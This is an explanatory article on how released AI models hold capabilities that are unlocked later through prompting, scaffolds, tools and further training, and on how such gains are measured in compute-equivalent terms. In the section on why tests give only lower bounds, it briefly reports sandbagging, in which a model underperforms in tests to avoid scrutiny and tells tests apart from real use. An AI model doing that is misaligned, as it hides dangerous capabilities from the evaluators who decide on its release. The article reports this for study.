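# How long released AI models hold capabilities that nobody has yet unlocked

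## What it means for a released model to hold unshown capabilities

An artificial intelligence (AI) model's latent capabilities are the things it could do with better instructions, better tools or some further training, but that nobody has yet shown it doing. The idea applies mainly to general-purpose models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, which write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. A company trains such a model once, at great cost, then tests and releases it. In the months that follow, users and researchers try things the company did not, and some of them get results that never appeared in the company's tests. This usually happens because people have learned more about how to use the model, while the model itself has stayed the same.

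Companies and governments decide how to handle a model's risks largely based on tests run before its release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, point out that this practice assumes a model's abilities come mainly from the computation and data used to train it. They argue that the practice works less well the more a model gains from other sources, such as extra computation during use or programs that outsiders build around it. The size of those later gains and the time people take to find them therefore affect how long a test result stays valid.

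### From training to use

Current general-purpose models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple, connected processing units. A model's weights are the numbers that express the strength of each connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on examples. After training, the weights determine what the model computes from any input. Some developers publish the weights, and a model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model. Other developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send requests to the model.

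Training has two main stages. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe pre-training as the stage that gives a model its broad base of knowledge. The network goes through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is the base model, which post-training then refines. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they have the model attempt tasks and reward the outputs they want. Post-training has traditionally needed a good deal of human labour but much less computation than pre-training, although Goemans and colleagues note that it has become more resource-intensive since late 2024.

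Inference means running a trained model. Someone types a prompt, such as a request for a travel plan, and the model computes an answer without changing its weights. The computation used to run a model, as opposed to training it, is called inference compute, and the amount can vary. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A system that replied at once answered "a sugar cube". Another system used more inference compute to write out its reasoning first, and it considered a pencil and a candle before reaching the correct answer.

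A scaffold is a program around the model. It can pass the model's output to a calculator or web browser, feed the result back, keep notes and repeat the cycle many times, so a model that only produces text can carry out long tasks. Scaffolds, prompts, tools and fine-tuning are all post-training enhancements, which are techniques applied after pre-training to improve performance. Elicitation is the deliberate effort to get a model to show the most it can do. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models and more pre-training. People with access to a model can keep making these newer kinds of improvements long after its release.

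### Three levels of capability

The capabilities a model has shown depend on who has tried what with it. The lowest level of demonstrated capability is what the developer and outside testers showed at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model in September, rates it Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry on the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities. Those ratings depend on the prompts, scaffolds and running times that the testers happened to use.

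The next level up is what the same model could do with enhancements that already exist. A scaffold from an older model may suit the new one very well, but nobody has time to try them all in the weeks before a release. The highest level includes enhancements that nobody has yet found. The border between known and unknown enhancements is blurred. For example, Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that Goemans and colleagues cite, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's maker. Code browsers and debuggers had existed for decades, but a working combination of these tools with a model was new.

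A little notation makes the relation between the levels exact. Let P(w, e) be the success rate on some task of a model with released weights w and enhancement e. Let T be the set of enhancements that the testers tried, K the set that exists at a given date, and F the set of everything that someone could feasibly apply. T lies inside K, and K inside F. The best result from a larger set can never be worse than the best result from a set within it, so:

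max P over T ≤ max P over K ≤ max P over F

Over time, K grows towards F while w stays fixed. Latent capability is the gap between the best result anyone has shown so far and the last of the three numbers. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it fits the scheme if we treat w as the starting weights and the change as part of e.

The word "feasibly" matters because someone with an unlimited budget for further training could in effect train a new model on top of the old one, and calling the result a latent capability of the original would mean little. Goemans and colleagues describe the absolute ceiling of a model's capabilities as an increasingly elusive target. They report that developers now tend to ask what somebody with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. The answer depends on who that is. A government with classified data or a stock of undisclosed software flaws may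 get results that a hobbyist with the same model cannot.

People also disagree about whether further training uncovers abilities or adds them. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay from Interconnects, a newsletter on language models, takes the first view and compares a model to a Formula 1 car. A team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year on aerodynamics and other adjustments, which can improve the car more than the new chassis did. The base model is the chassis, and post-training extracts and amplifies behaviour that is already there. The opposing view is that post-training teaches specific skills. The essay accepts that this happens, and says the hard part is telling an entirely new skill from one the model encountered in pre-training.

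Whether enhancements add skills or uncover them has limited importance for judging the danger of a released model, since a skill that is easy to add is as dangerous as one that is easy to uncover. The distinction matters more for prediction. If enhancements mostly uncover skills, the base model sets a ceiling, and the gains from any one set of weights should eventually run out. Goemans and colleagues record a similar objection to their own argument, which is that many of the striking results with scaffolds came from models at or near the frontier, so the base model still limits what a scaffold can achieve. They add that extra inference compute did little for earlier models, and that reinforcement learning made later ones more responsive to it. An enhancement that greatly improves one model may therefore do almost nothing for another. Goemans and colleagues reply that even if frontier models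 still set the upper limit, more people can reach dangerous results as cheaper and more accessible models improve.

### Discovery lag and adoption lag

Two delays separate a model's release from the day people make full use of it. A hypothetical model, Heron, will illustrate the difference.

Heron's developer releases it in January 2024. Tests at release show that it can write short pieces of code but loses track in anything longer. In September 2024, a university group publishes a scaffold that lets Heron translate a whole program out of an obsolete programming language, run the program's tests, and correct its own mistakes until the tests pass. Heron's weights have not changed since January. The eight months from release to this first demonstration are the discovery lag. Banks and insurers own many old programs, but they have to hear of the method, check it, get security approval, and retrain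 staff. Translation by Heron does not become routine among them until March 2026. The eighteen months from the demonstration to routine use are the adoption lag. The developer withdraws Heron in October 2026, seven months after this use became routine.

The two lags have different causes. Discovery depends on how many people experiment with a model, how skilled they are and what an experiment costs. Adoption depends on budgets, habits, regulation and trust. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), a survey of its business customers published in December, reports that the main constraint on organisations is now their own readiness rather than model performance. This finding concerns only adoption. Companies can be slow to use an ability that everyone in the field knows about, and even a field full of eager users can overlook an ability for years.

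All of these dates are harder to establish for a real model than for Heron. "Ordinary use" needs a threshold, and the choice of threshold partly determines the length of the lag. "First demonstration" in practice means first public demonstration. If a criminal group or an intelligence service had found the method in May 2024, it would have kept quiet, and the true discovery lag would be four months rather than eight.

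Withdrawal distorts the record in the other direction. Researchers tend to move on to the newest models, so some of Heron's abilities will never be found and will have no discovery date. Statisticians call such data censored. An average over only the lags that ended leaves out those that were still running when people lost interest, so it tends to be too short. Withdrawal hardly applies to an open-weight model, because copies remain on other people's computers and the search can go on.

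### Two meanings of "capability overhang"

Writers on AI use the phrase "capability overhang" for both kinds of delay, often without saying which they mean. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses it for latent capability in his newsletter *Import AI 321* (Clark, 2023). Writing in March 2023 about OpenAI's new model GPT-4, he said that at release neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent" of the model's abilities. He called the applications of the day "the comparatively dumb ones" and expected people to discover better ones collectively over months and years. He also concluded that nobody knew the full range of plausible misuse. Goemans and colleagues use the phrase in the same way when they call for forecasts of the gap between base models and their enhanced versions.

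The other meaning concerns abilities that some people already know and use. OpenAI's December 2025 survey, *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), stated that models can do far more than most organisations have built into their work. A month later, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) called this an overhang, which it defined as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), from the same month, compares what AI can do with the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. That is a slightly different gap, since an office may use a tool heavily and gain little. This second meaning has caught on in business. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the concept kept coming up at Davos.

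In Heron's case, translating whole programs was part of the overhang in Clark's sense until September 2024, and part of the overhang in OpenAI's sense from then until March 2026. Only the second kind can be measured directly, by comparing users with each other. OpenAI compares how much reasoning heavy and typical subscribers have the model perform, and finds a sevenfold difference. It admits that this is an imperfect proxy because it does not measure the most the tools can do. OpenAI also sells the tools, so it has an interest in persuading customers that they use them too little. If every subscriber caught up with the heaviest users, the overhang in OpenAI's sense would shrink, but the overhang in Clark's sense might barely change.

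Wider adoption should still shorten the discovery lag, because it leads to more experiments. OpenAI remarks that it takes a community of people exploring the tools to find new uses for them.

### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Nobody can observe latent capability directly, because every test uses some particular enhancement. In the notation above, a test estimates P(w, e) for one or a few values of e, whereas the ceiling is the maximum over all of F. A model that passes a test can do the task, unless luck or leaked answers explain the result, but a model that fails might still succeed with a different prompt, scaffold or amount of computation.

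Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. If a model distinguishes 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^100 possible prompts of just twenty fragments. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and experienced testers know where to look, so a long and skilful but failed search is real evidence, though not proof, that the ceiling is low.

A model that fails a question may answer it correctly when the question is reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), researchers gave language models several paraphrases of the same questions. They measured A_any, the share of questions a model answered correctly in at least one paraphrase, and A_strict, the share it answered correctly in all of them. Accuracy on the original wording fell between the two and was substantially below A_any. The researchers interpret the gap between original accuracy and A_any as latent knowledge, but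 luck may explain part of it. A blind guess on a four-option question is right 25 percent of the time, while at least one of five independent guesses is right about 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.75^5).

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites 2024 work by the evaluation organisation METR, which found that results on certain multi-step tasks depended much more on how testers elicited a model's capabilities than on which model version they tested. *Frontier Lag* argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits the elicitation method is only a claim about a testing configuration.

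Training can also lower a model's test scores. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal looks like a failure in a test of dangerous knowledge. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI therefore counted refusals in its biological and chemical tests as successes, and calls the result a conservative upper bound on performance. It is an upper bound only in a narrow sense, because it corrects for refusals but not for other causes of failure. In the same document, OpenAI describes its evaluations in general as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", and lists more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs and different scaffolds as ways that might bring out more. Bengio and colleagues describe a harder case, sandbagging, in which a model performs below its abilities in a test, possibly to avoid scrutiny or restrictions. They report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often,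 so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

A test score can understate the most a model could do while overstating how useful it is in everyday work. Bengio and colleagues find that pre-release test results often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. A critic who finds a new model disappointing at the office can therefore be right, and so can an evaluator who fears what the same weights may do in two years.

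Researchers get direct evidence of a model's unshown capabilities only when someone applies a new enhancement to the old weights and compares the new score with the earlier one. They can report the difference in test points or as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve performance as much. Either figure reflects only the capabilities found so far.

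## Measuring an improvement in units of training compute

Test scores are a poor unit for comparing post-training enhancements, because a point represents a different amount of improvement on each test. Ten more points on competition mathematics may take a far better model than ten more points on a multiple-choice knowledge quiz. The compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, gives enhancements a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023) introduced the measure and estimated the gain for more than a dozen techniques, using results that other researchers had published since 2020 rather than new experiments.

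Training compute can serve as a yardstick because models trained with more of it score higher on most tests, often in a fairly regular way. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter per token, where the parameters are the model's weights and the tokens are the word fragments in its training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10^23 operations.

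### Four steps and a ratio

Davidson and colleagues define the gain in four steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C', the training compute that would bring a model without the enhancement to p*.
4. Divide the second amount of compute by the first: CEG = C'/C.

A CEG of 5 means that the enhanced model scores like a plain model trained with five times as much compute, and a CEG of 1 means no improvement. Each CEG applies only to a particular test. More pre-training helps with almost everything, whereas a calculator helps only with arithmetic, so a CEG of 5 on a mathematics test does not make a model as good overall as five times the training compute would. The definition also assumes compute-optimal training, in which the model size and the amount of text are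 balanced to get the best score from the compute used.

The third step is the difficult one because it requires a model that usually does not exist. Training GPT-4 took about $50 million of compute, and nobody will spend that much just to make a comparison. Davidson and colleagues got around this problem in two ways.

### A lower bound from two existing models

If a small model with an enhancement beats a larger plain model, a plain model would need more training compute than the larger one to match the small one. The ratio of the two models' training compute is therefore a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It outscored GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. Training took 3.1 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3 and 1.5 × 10^22 for Toolformer,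 so the CEG on those questions is above 20. If both models were trained on the same amount of text, the ratio of their sizes can be used instead.

This method can show that a gain is large but not how large, because the comparison stops at the largest model tested without the technique. If a model using the technique beats that model, which had 20 times the training compute, the gain may be equivalent to 21 times the compute or 2,000 times.

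*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind. Strong models wrote scaffolds to help weaker ones with tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. The best scaffold raised a weaker model's score by 0.423, to 0.912 out of 1, and on several tasks the model beat Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had no scaffold. Converting this result into a CEG would require the training compute of both models, and the research group Epoch AI had no such estimates for the Gemini family in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). It is also unclear whether to count the strong model's compute, because that model does much of the reasoning once, in advance, and stores the result in the scaffold. Davidson and colleagues noted a similar problem with fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's answers, a technique that cannot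 improve the largest models because they have no better teacher.

### A line through the scores

The second way is to fit a line to the scores of plain models at different scales, and to read off the compute that would match the enhanced score. Davidson and colleagues assumed that score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so that every tenfold increase adds the same number of points. If multiplying compute by R adds D points, then an enhancement that adds d points has a gain of

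CEG = R^(d/D)

They applied this to verification, in which a model writes many candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model, the verifier, picks one. Earlier verifiers were trained only on whether the final answer was right. Hunter Lightman and colleagues used process-based feedback, training a verifier on people's judgments of each step of the reasoning. This raised the score by about 8 points. With the older kind of verifier, the small model scored 52 percent, and a model with roughly 200 times as much pre-training compute scored 72 percent. Since 200 times the compute added 20 points, a gain of 8 points is equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

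Because the points are in the exponent, small errors in them change the gain considerably. An improvement of 6 points would have given a gain of about 5, and 10 points would have given 14.

The same method failed on Minerva, which Google made by training its language model PaLM further on 118 gigabytes of scientific text, cleaned to keep the mathematical notation intact. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat plain PaLM with 540 billion. Google had trained both sizes of PaLM on the same 780 billion tokens, so the improvement was equivalent to multiplying training compute by at least 540/8, or about 67. The fitted line gave an estimate of 1,700. When Google added majority voting, in which the model answers each question many times and submits the most common answer, the estimate rose to 1,200,000.

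Even for the smallest Minerva, a gain of that size would imply a plain PaLM trained with about 4.5 × 10^28 operations, over 2,000 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues called some of these results implausibly high and took them as a sign that the line does not describe how scores actually rise. When plain models improve slowly on a test, the line is nearly flat and must be extended very far to reach the enhanced score. If a tenfold increase in compute adds only 5 points, an improvement of 30 points amounts to a millionfold increase. On GSM8k, a set of school-level word problems, fine-tuning and voting together gave a CEG of only 6. Epoch AI notes that a very large CEG can also correspond to a training run that nobody could carry out, because not enough text exists for it.

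### Gains and costs in the 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five classes: tools, prompting, scaffolds, solution choice (producing several answers and picking one) and data (better examples for fine-tuning). For each technique, they estimated the gain, the one-time compute needed for any fine-tuning, and the extra compute used every time the model answers.

| Class | Technique | Gain (CEG) | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training | Inference cost, as a multiple of the plain model's |
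|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Tools | Looking up similar passages in a text database | over 43 on one dataset, lower on others | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
| Prompting | Showing a few solved examples | over 26 on one benchmark, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
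| Scaffolds | LATS, an agent that explores and tests alternative solutions | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 |
| Solution choice | Verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Solution choice | Process-based feedback for the verifier | about 8 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.001% | 1 |
| Data | Cleaned scientific text (Minerva) | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | about 10% | 1 |
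| Data | Fine-tuning on coding puzzles the model wrote and solved itself | over 22 on a coding benchmark | about 0.04% | 1 |
| Data | InstructGPT: training on human examples and preferences | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | about 0.31% | 1 |

Most of the gains are equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, and many to more than 20 times. Epoch AI's summary of the survey, also titled *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gives a typical range of 5 to 30 times on relevant benchmarks. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as pre-training. For a model as expensive as GPT-4, 1 percent is about $500,000 and 0.01 percent is about $5,000, which a small company or university group could afford. Davidson and colleagues concluded that developers should allow for later improvements when they judge whether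 a model is safe to release.

These costs leave out human labour. The training data for process-based feedback contained 800,000 judgments on single steps of reasoning, which would have taken more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each. The 0.001 percent in the table is therefore a poor measure of what the project cost.

How much the inference cost matters depends on how the model is used. The verifier in the table makes each answer 200 times as expensive, because the model has to write 100 solutions and the verifier has to read them all. A company with millions of customers would hesitate to pay that, but it would hardly matter to someone who wants a model to solve one problem once.

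### What distorts the ratio

A high CEG can mean that an enhancement works well or that extra pre-training does little on the test in question. When no amount of pre-training would help, the ratio is meaningless. A language model cannot run code or search the web without a program that connects it to those things, so the gain from turning a bare model into an agent cannot be expressed in units of compute. For this reason the survey contains few figures for scaffolds. Davidson and colleagues did compare two agents, LATS and the older ReAct, on a question-answering test, and LATS scored 39 points higher. GPT-4 had outscored GPT-3.5 by 15 points with perhaps ten times the training compute, so the formula gives LATS a CEG of 10^(39/15), or about 400. The trend line behind this estimate rests on two data points, and Davidson and colleagues called the result very uncertain.

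Many of the models in the survey were also far from compute-optimal. PaLM's largest version was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter, whereas later research recommended about 20. It therefore scored lower than a model trained with that much compute should, which made it too easy for a small enhanced model to beat. Davidson and colleagues checked how much this mattered by estimating the gain from chain of thought again with better-trained models from Anthropic. On seven benchmarks the gain was between 1.2 and 2, compared with more than 9 on several of the PaLM tests. Part of the drop is probably because the second set of tests involved less mathematics. On an eighth benchmark, the larger Anthropic model did worse than the smaller one, and the formula returned a meaningless 0.05 even though chain of thought clearly helped the larger model.

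The choice of tests creates a further bias. Researchers who introduce a technique have reason to report the benchmarks on which it does best, and to compare it with a larger model when the comparison makes it look good. InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 comes from the preferences of human judges, which its training aimed to satisfy. Toolformer, by contrast, did not improve noticeably at translation even though it could call a translation system. Davidson and colleagues added to the bias by generally keeping the comparison with the highest ratio when a benchmark allowed several.

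Two of the 13 estimates by Davidson and colleagues compare models from different families, which differ in design and training data as well as compute. One is for Orca, a small model fine-tuned on the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which roughly matched ChatGPT. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how much compute ChatGPT had taken, so they guessed that it was between 4 and 24 times as much as Orca. The gain of 10 is the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale.

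They argue that the estimates are noisy individually but informative together. Averaging tends to cancel random errors, but it does not remove a shared bias. Undertrained large models, favourable benchmarks and the rule of keeping the highest ratio all bias the figures upwards, while the use of lower bounds biases them downwards by an unknown amount. It seems safest to read "5 to 30" as the gain on tests where a technique works well.

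### The same technique at different scales

The gain from an improvement depends on the size of the model. Chain of thought helped large models more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer did not learn to use their tools well. A figure measured on a 2022 model may therefore be wrong for a much larger successor.

When gains depend on scale, two ways of defining the gain give different results. Davidson and colleagues measure how much more compute a plain model needs to match an enhanced one. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, measure how much less compute the enhanced model needs to match the plain one. Suppose that both models score 20 points at 10^20 operations, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the plain model and 20 to the enhanced one. At 10^22 operations, the plain model scores 40 and the enhanced model 60. The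 plain model would need 10^24 operations to reach 60, so the gain is 100-fold by the first definition. The enhanced model needs only 10^21 to reach 40, so the gain is 10-fold by the second.

A more careful approach is to treat the gain as a function of compute, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues do in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models using the transformer, the design on which current models are based, and the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

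That experiment concerned the design of the network, but gains after pre-training also seem to depend on the model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters, then applied reinforcement learning to some of them. Models that had been pre-trained for longer gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

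Scaffolds show a less regular pattern, and a single CEG for them would hide how much the gain depends on the model and the type of scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested three scaffolds on five models with the same questions. The preregistered prediction was that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the harder questions, however, the strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most from the more structured scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold changed its score by as much as 28 points. A scaffold with several cooperating agents beat the simplest scaffold on those questions for Anthropic's models, but not for the Google and OpenAI models.

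### Whether gains multiply

Serious users of a model combine several enhancements, so an estimate of what the model could still gain depends on how their gains combine. If gains multiplied, five techniques that each matched a fivefold increase in training compute would together match a 3,125-fold increase, and ten would match an increase of almost ten million-fold. Davidson and colleagues thought this unlikely. They suspected diminishing returns when several techniques serve the same task, but found too few studies that reported both separate and combined results to test the idea. Gundlach and colleagues later overlooked these doubts when they cited them as an example of the conventional view that gains multiply.

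One of the survey's most striking figures, 3,900 for InstructGPT, is the product of a gain of 30 from fine-tuning on human examples and a further gain of 130 from the reinforcement learning that followed. The second gain was measured against a model that already had the first, so the two do not overlap. But the product is correct only if fine-tuning still gives a gain of 30 for a model trained with 130 times as much compute, and nobody had tested that.

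For AlphaCode, a coding system introduced in 2022, DeepMind added six techniques one after another to a model with about a billion parameters. With 1,000 candidate programs per problem, the share of problems the model solved rose from 6.7 to 12.2 percent, although three of the six techniques slightly lowered the score when they were added. Together, the six techniques improved performance about as much as a sixfold increase in training compute would have.

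Gundlach and colleagues ran a controlled test, though on changes to pre-training. They started with a small modern transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much each swap reduced efficiency. Multiplying the separate effects of four components predicted that the modern design would be 3.55 times as efficient as the old one. When they replaced all four at once, the measured factor was only 1.33. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplication predicted a factor of 21.7, but they measured 7.9. The size of the shortfall depends on the method, since using individual training curves instead of fitted scaling laws would have given 2.7 and 5.9. They compare the effect to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because nothing around it fits.

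This suggests that the components of the modern design work better together, so removing any one of them does extra damage, rather than that returns diminish. When parts complement each other, multiplying their individual effects overstates the total if the experimenter removes parts and understates it if the experimenter adds them. Suppose a web browser and a planning scaffold are each useless alone but give a fourfold gain together. Removing either one from the full system loses the fourfold gain, so multiplying the two losses gives 16. Adding either one to the plain model does nothing, so multiplying those two results gives 1. If two techniques instead do the same job, each might give a fourfold gain when added alone, and both together would still give 4, while multiplication predicts 16.

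Researchers usually measure a post-training enhancement by adding it to a simpler baseline. Multiplying gains measured this way overstates the combined gain when the techniques overlap, as majority voting and a verifier probably do, since both select among many answers, and understates it when the techniques depend on each other, as tools and agent scaffolds often do. No general correction exists, so the only reliable way to find the combined gain is to test the techniques together.

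### Newer measurements

Later work only partly supports the 2023 range. Epoch AI estimated a gain of about 10 for reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. That is well inside the range, but the individual estimates ran from 1 to 100 and came from fitted curves rather than a controlled experiment.

The controlled measurements concern pre-training, and they are smaller. Sanderson and colleagues found a combined gain of up to a factor of 3.5 in small language models. Gundlach and colleagues found that most single components were worth less than a factor of 2. Neither result is direct evidence about tools or prompts. Gundlach and colleagues also show how far an estimate based on published results can differ from an experimental one. An earlier study of hundreds of published models had concluded that training became 22,000 times as efficient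 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold improvement in small models. Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale, and they reached a total factor of 3,360 by extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute.

The second estimate for chain of thought is more relevant to the survey's range because the survey included that technique. The fall from above 9 to below 2 suggests that some of the other figures would also shrink with better-trained models and a broader set of tests. Davidson and colleagues recommended experiments that would test this, using enhanced and plain models from one family, compute-optimal training and benchmarks chosen beforehand.

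Other estimates measure how fast gains accumulate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements make models three times as efficient every year. Nearly all the enhancements behind its analysis date from 2022 and 2023, so the trend has a short history. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure for the field as a whole: from 2023 to 2025, the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, including gains from post-training. For pre-training alone, the factor was about 3 a year from 2012 to 2023. Dividing the total by the pre-training figure would leave a factor of 5 to 20 a year for post-training, but only if pre-training progress had not sped up in the meantime. These figures also compare newer models with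 older ones, so they do not show how much anyone got out of the same weights.

In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues still cited the survey as evidence that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute. The survey's only gains that large come from Minerva and InstructGPT, and Davidson and colleagues had reservations about both results. Goemans and colleagues also call for more research into measuring such gains.

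The 2023 figures may also not apply to current models, because many of those figures use GPT-3 or PaLM as the plain baseline. Those models had little or no training in following instructions and did not reason at length unless prompted to. Developers now build much of this training and reasoning into their models before release, and Goemans and colleagues describe standard tools and prompting methods as ubiquitous. The choice of baseline can determine whether there seems to be any progress at all. In a projection by Gundlach and colleagues, one series of ever larger transformers improves by about 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM, but does not improve at all relative to a slightly simpler transformer. For a model released in 2026, the relevant gain is the improvement over what its developer shipped, so techniques the developer has already built in have little left to add.

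## What further training gets out of the same base model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and thousands of people have published models they made this way. These models are the best available record of how much a base model can gain after its release. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 of them, dating from 2022 to 2026. They estimated the best score people can expect from post-training a base model with a given amount of pre-training compute, and checked whether that score rose as post-training methods improved.

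### The best scores at each level of compute

Most of the scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that closed in March 2025. Its six tests cover instruction following (IFEval), hard competition mathematics (MATH Level 5), graduate-level science (GPQA), broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and two kinds of reasoning (BBH and MUSR). For each model, Zhang and colleagues took the score and z, the base-10 logarithm of the compute spent on pre-training its base model. They then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the scores on each test:

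q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

Here y₀ is the lowest score the curve allows, y₀ + L is the highest, and a and b determine where and how steeply the curve rises.

Zhang and colleagues fitted their curve to the 98th percentile of scores, rather than the middle as an ordinary fit would, so that 98 percent of the models with a given amount of compute should score on or below it. To do this, they gave a model above the curve 49 times the weight of a model the same distance below it (0.98 against 0.02). They avoided using the single highest score because it depends on luck and on how many people tried. For example, one model built on the smallest version of Llama 3.2 scored 48 percent in mathematics, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8 percent. Leaked test questions can produce an outlier like that.

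To test whether the curve moves over time, the researchers divided the leaderboard into four periods, fitted the curve to one period, and measured what share of models from the next period scored on or below it. Better post-training would push that share below 98 percent. On GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH and MUSR, it stayed within two percentage points of 98. The share fell lower in mathematics, especially in the earliest comparison, and instruction following showed a smaller drop.

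The two points refer to the share of models, not their scores. The result would still count as stable if 4 percent of the newer models beat the curve instead of the expected 2 percent. The test is also fairly easy to pass. Averaged over all six tests, the sigmoid missed the intended share by 2.2 points, while a flat line that ignored compute missed it by only 3.6.

The gain from post-training also depends on the subject. The developers' own base models already scored close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, but far below it in mathematics and instruction following. Zhang and colleagues also compared base models with the best post-trained model that anyone had built on them, and found a large improvement in mathematics and instruction following and a much smaller one on the other four tests. A plausible reason is that a model can learn to follow a format or work in steps from a modest number of examples,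 but can learn new facts only by training on more text.

### Old base models with newer training

When two base models used equal training compute, the newer one may still have learned from better data, so a rising curve can reflect better base models as well as better post-training. For models with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the top score in mathematics rose from 3 to 94 percent over the period their data covers, and the top score on MMLU-Pro from 15 to 52 percent. Several generations of base models came out during that period, so nobody can credit those increases to post-training alone.

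Another comparison comes closer to a direct measurement. After the leaderboard closed, Zhang and colleagues ran the same tests on another 2,400 open-weight models, including releases up to March 2026. They split the models released after the closure into those built on new base families and those built on families already on the leaderboard, such as Mistral 7B, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The older families' base weights had been public since before March 2025, and people had had up to a year to try newer training methods on them.

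On most tests, the newly tested models scored at or below the old curve, so another year of work had not taken old base models past the best results that people had already obtained from comparable ones. The main exception was mathematics, where the curve rose, but mostly for base models trained with a lot of compute and hardly at all for small ones.

The method behind that result could miss some gains. The curve pools many base models, so a weak one could improve by 20 points and still score below the curve. The sample also favours popular models on a public website, many of them small. Every model went through the same test procedure, so an improvement that requires a special prompt, a tool or repeated attempts would not appear.

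### Reasoning training

Post-training changed considerably while these models were coming out. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. The main method is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One round goes as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight.
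2. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with an above-average reward become more likely and the others less likely.

The model produces eight answers to a problem without being shown how to solve it. If two are right, the average reward is 0.25, and the algorithm makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of training can therefore help only if the model already succeeds occasionally.

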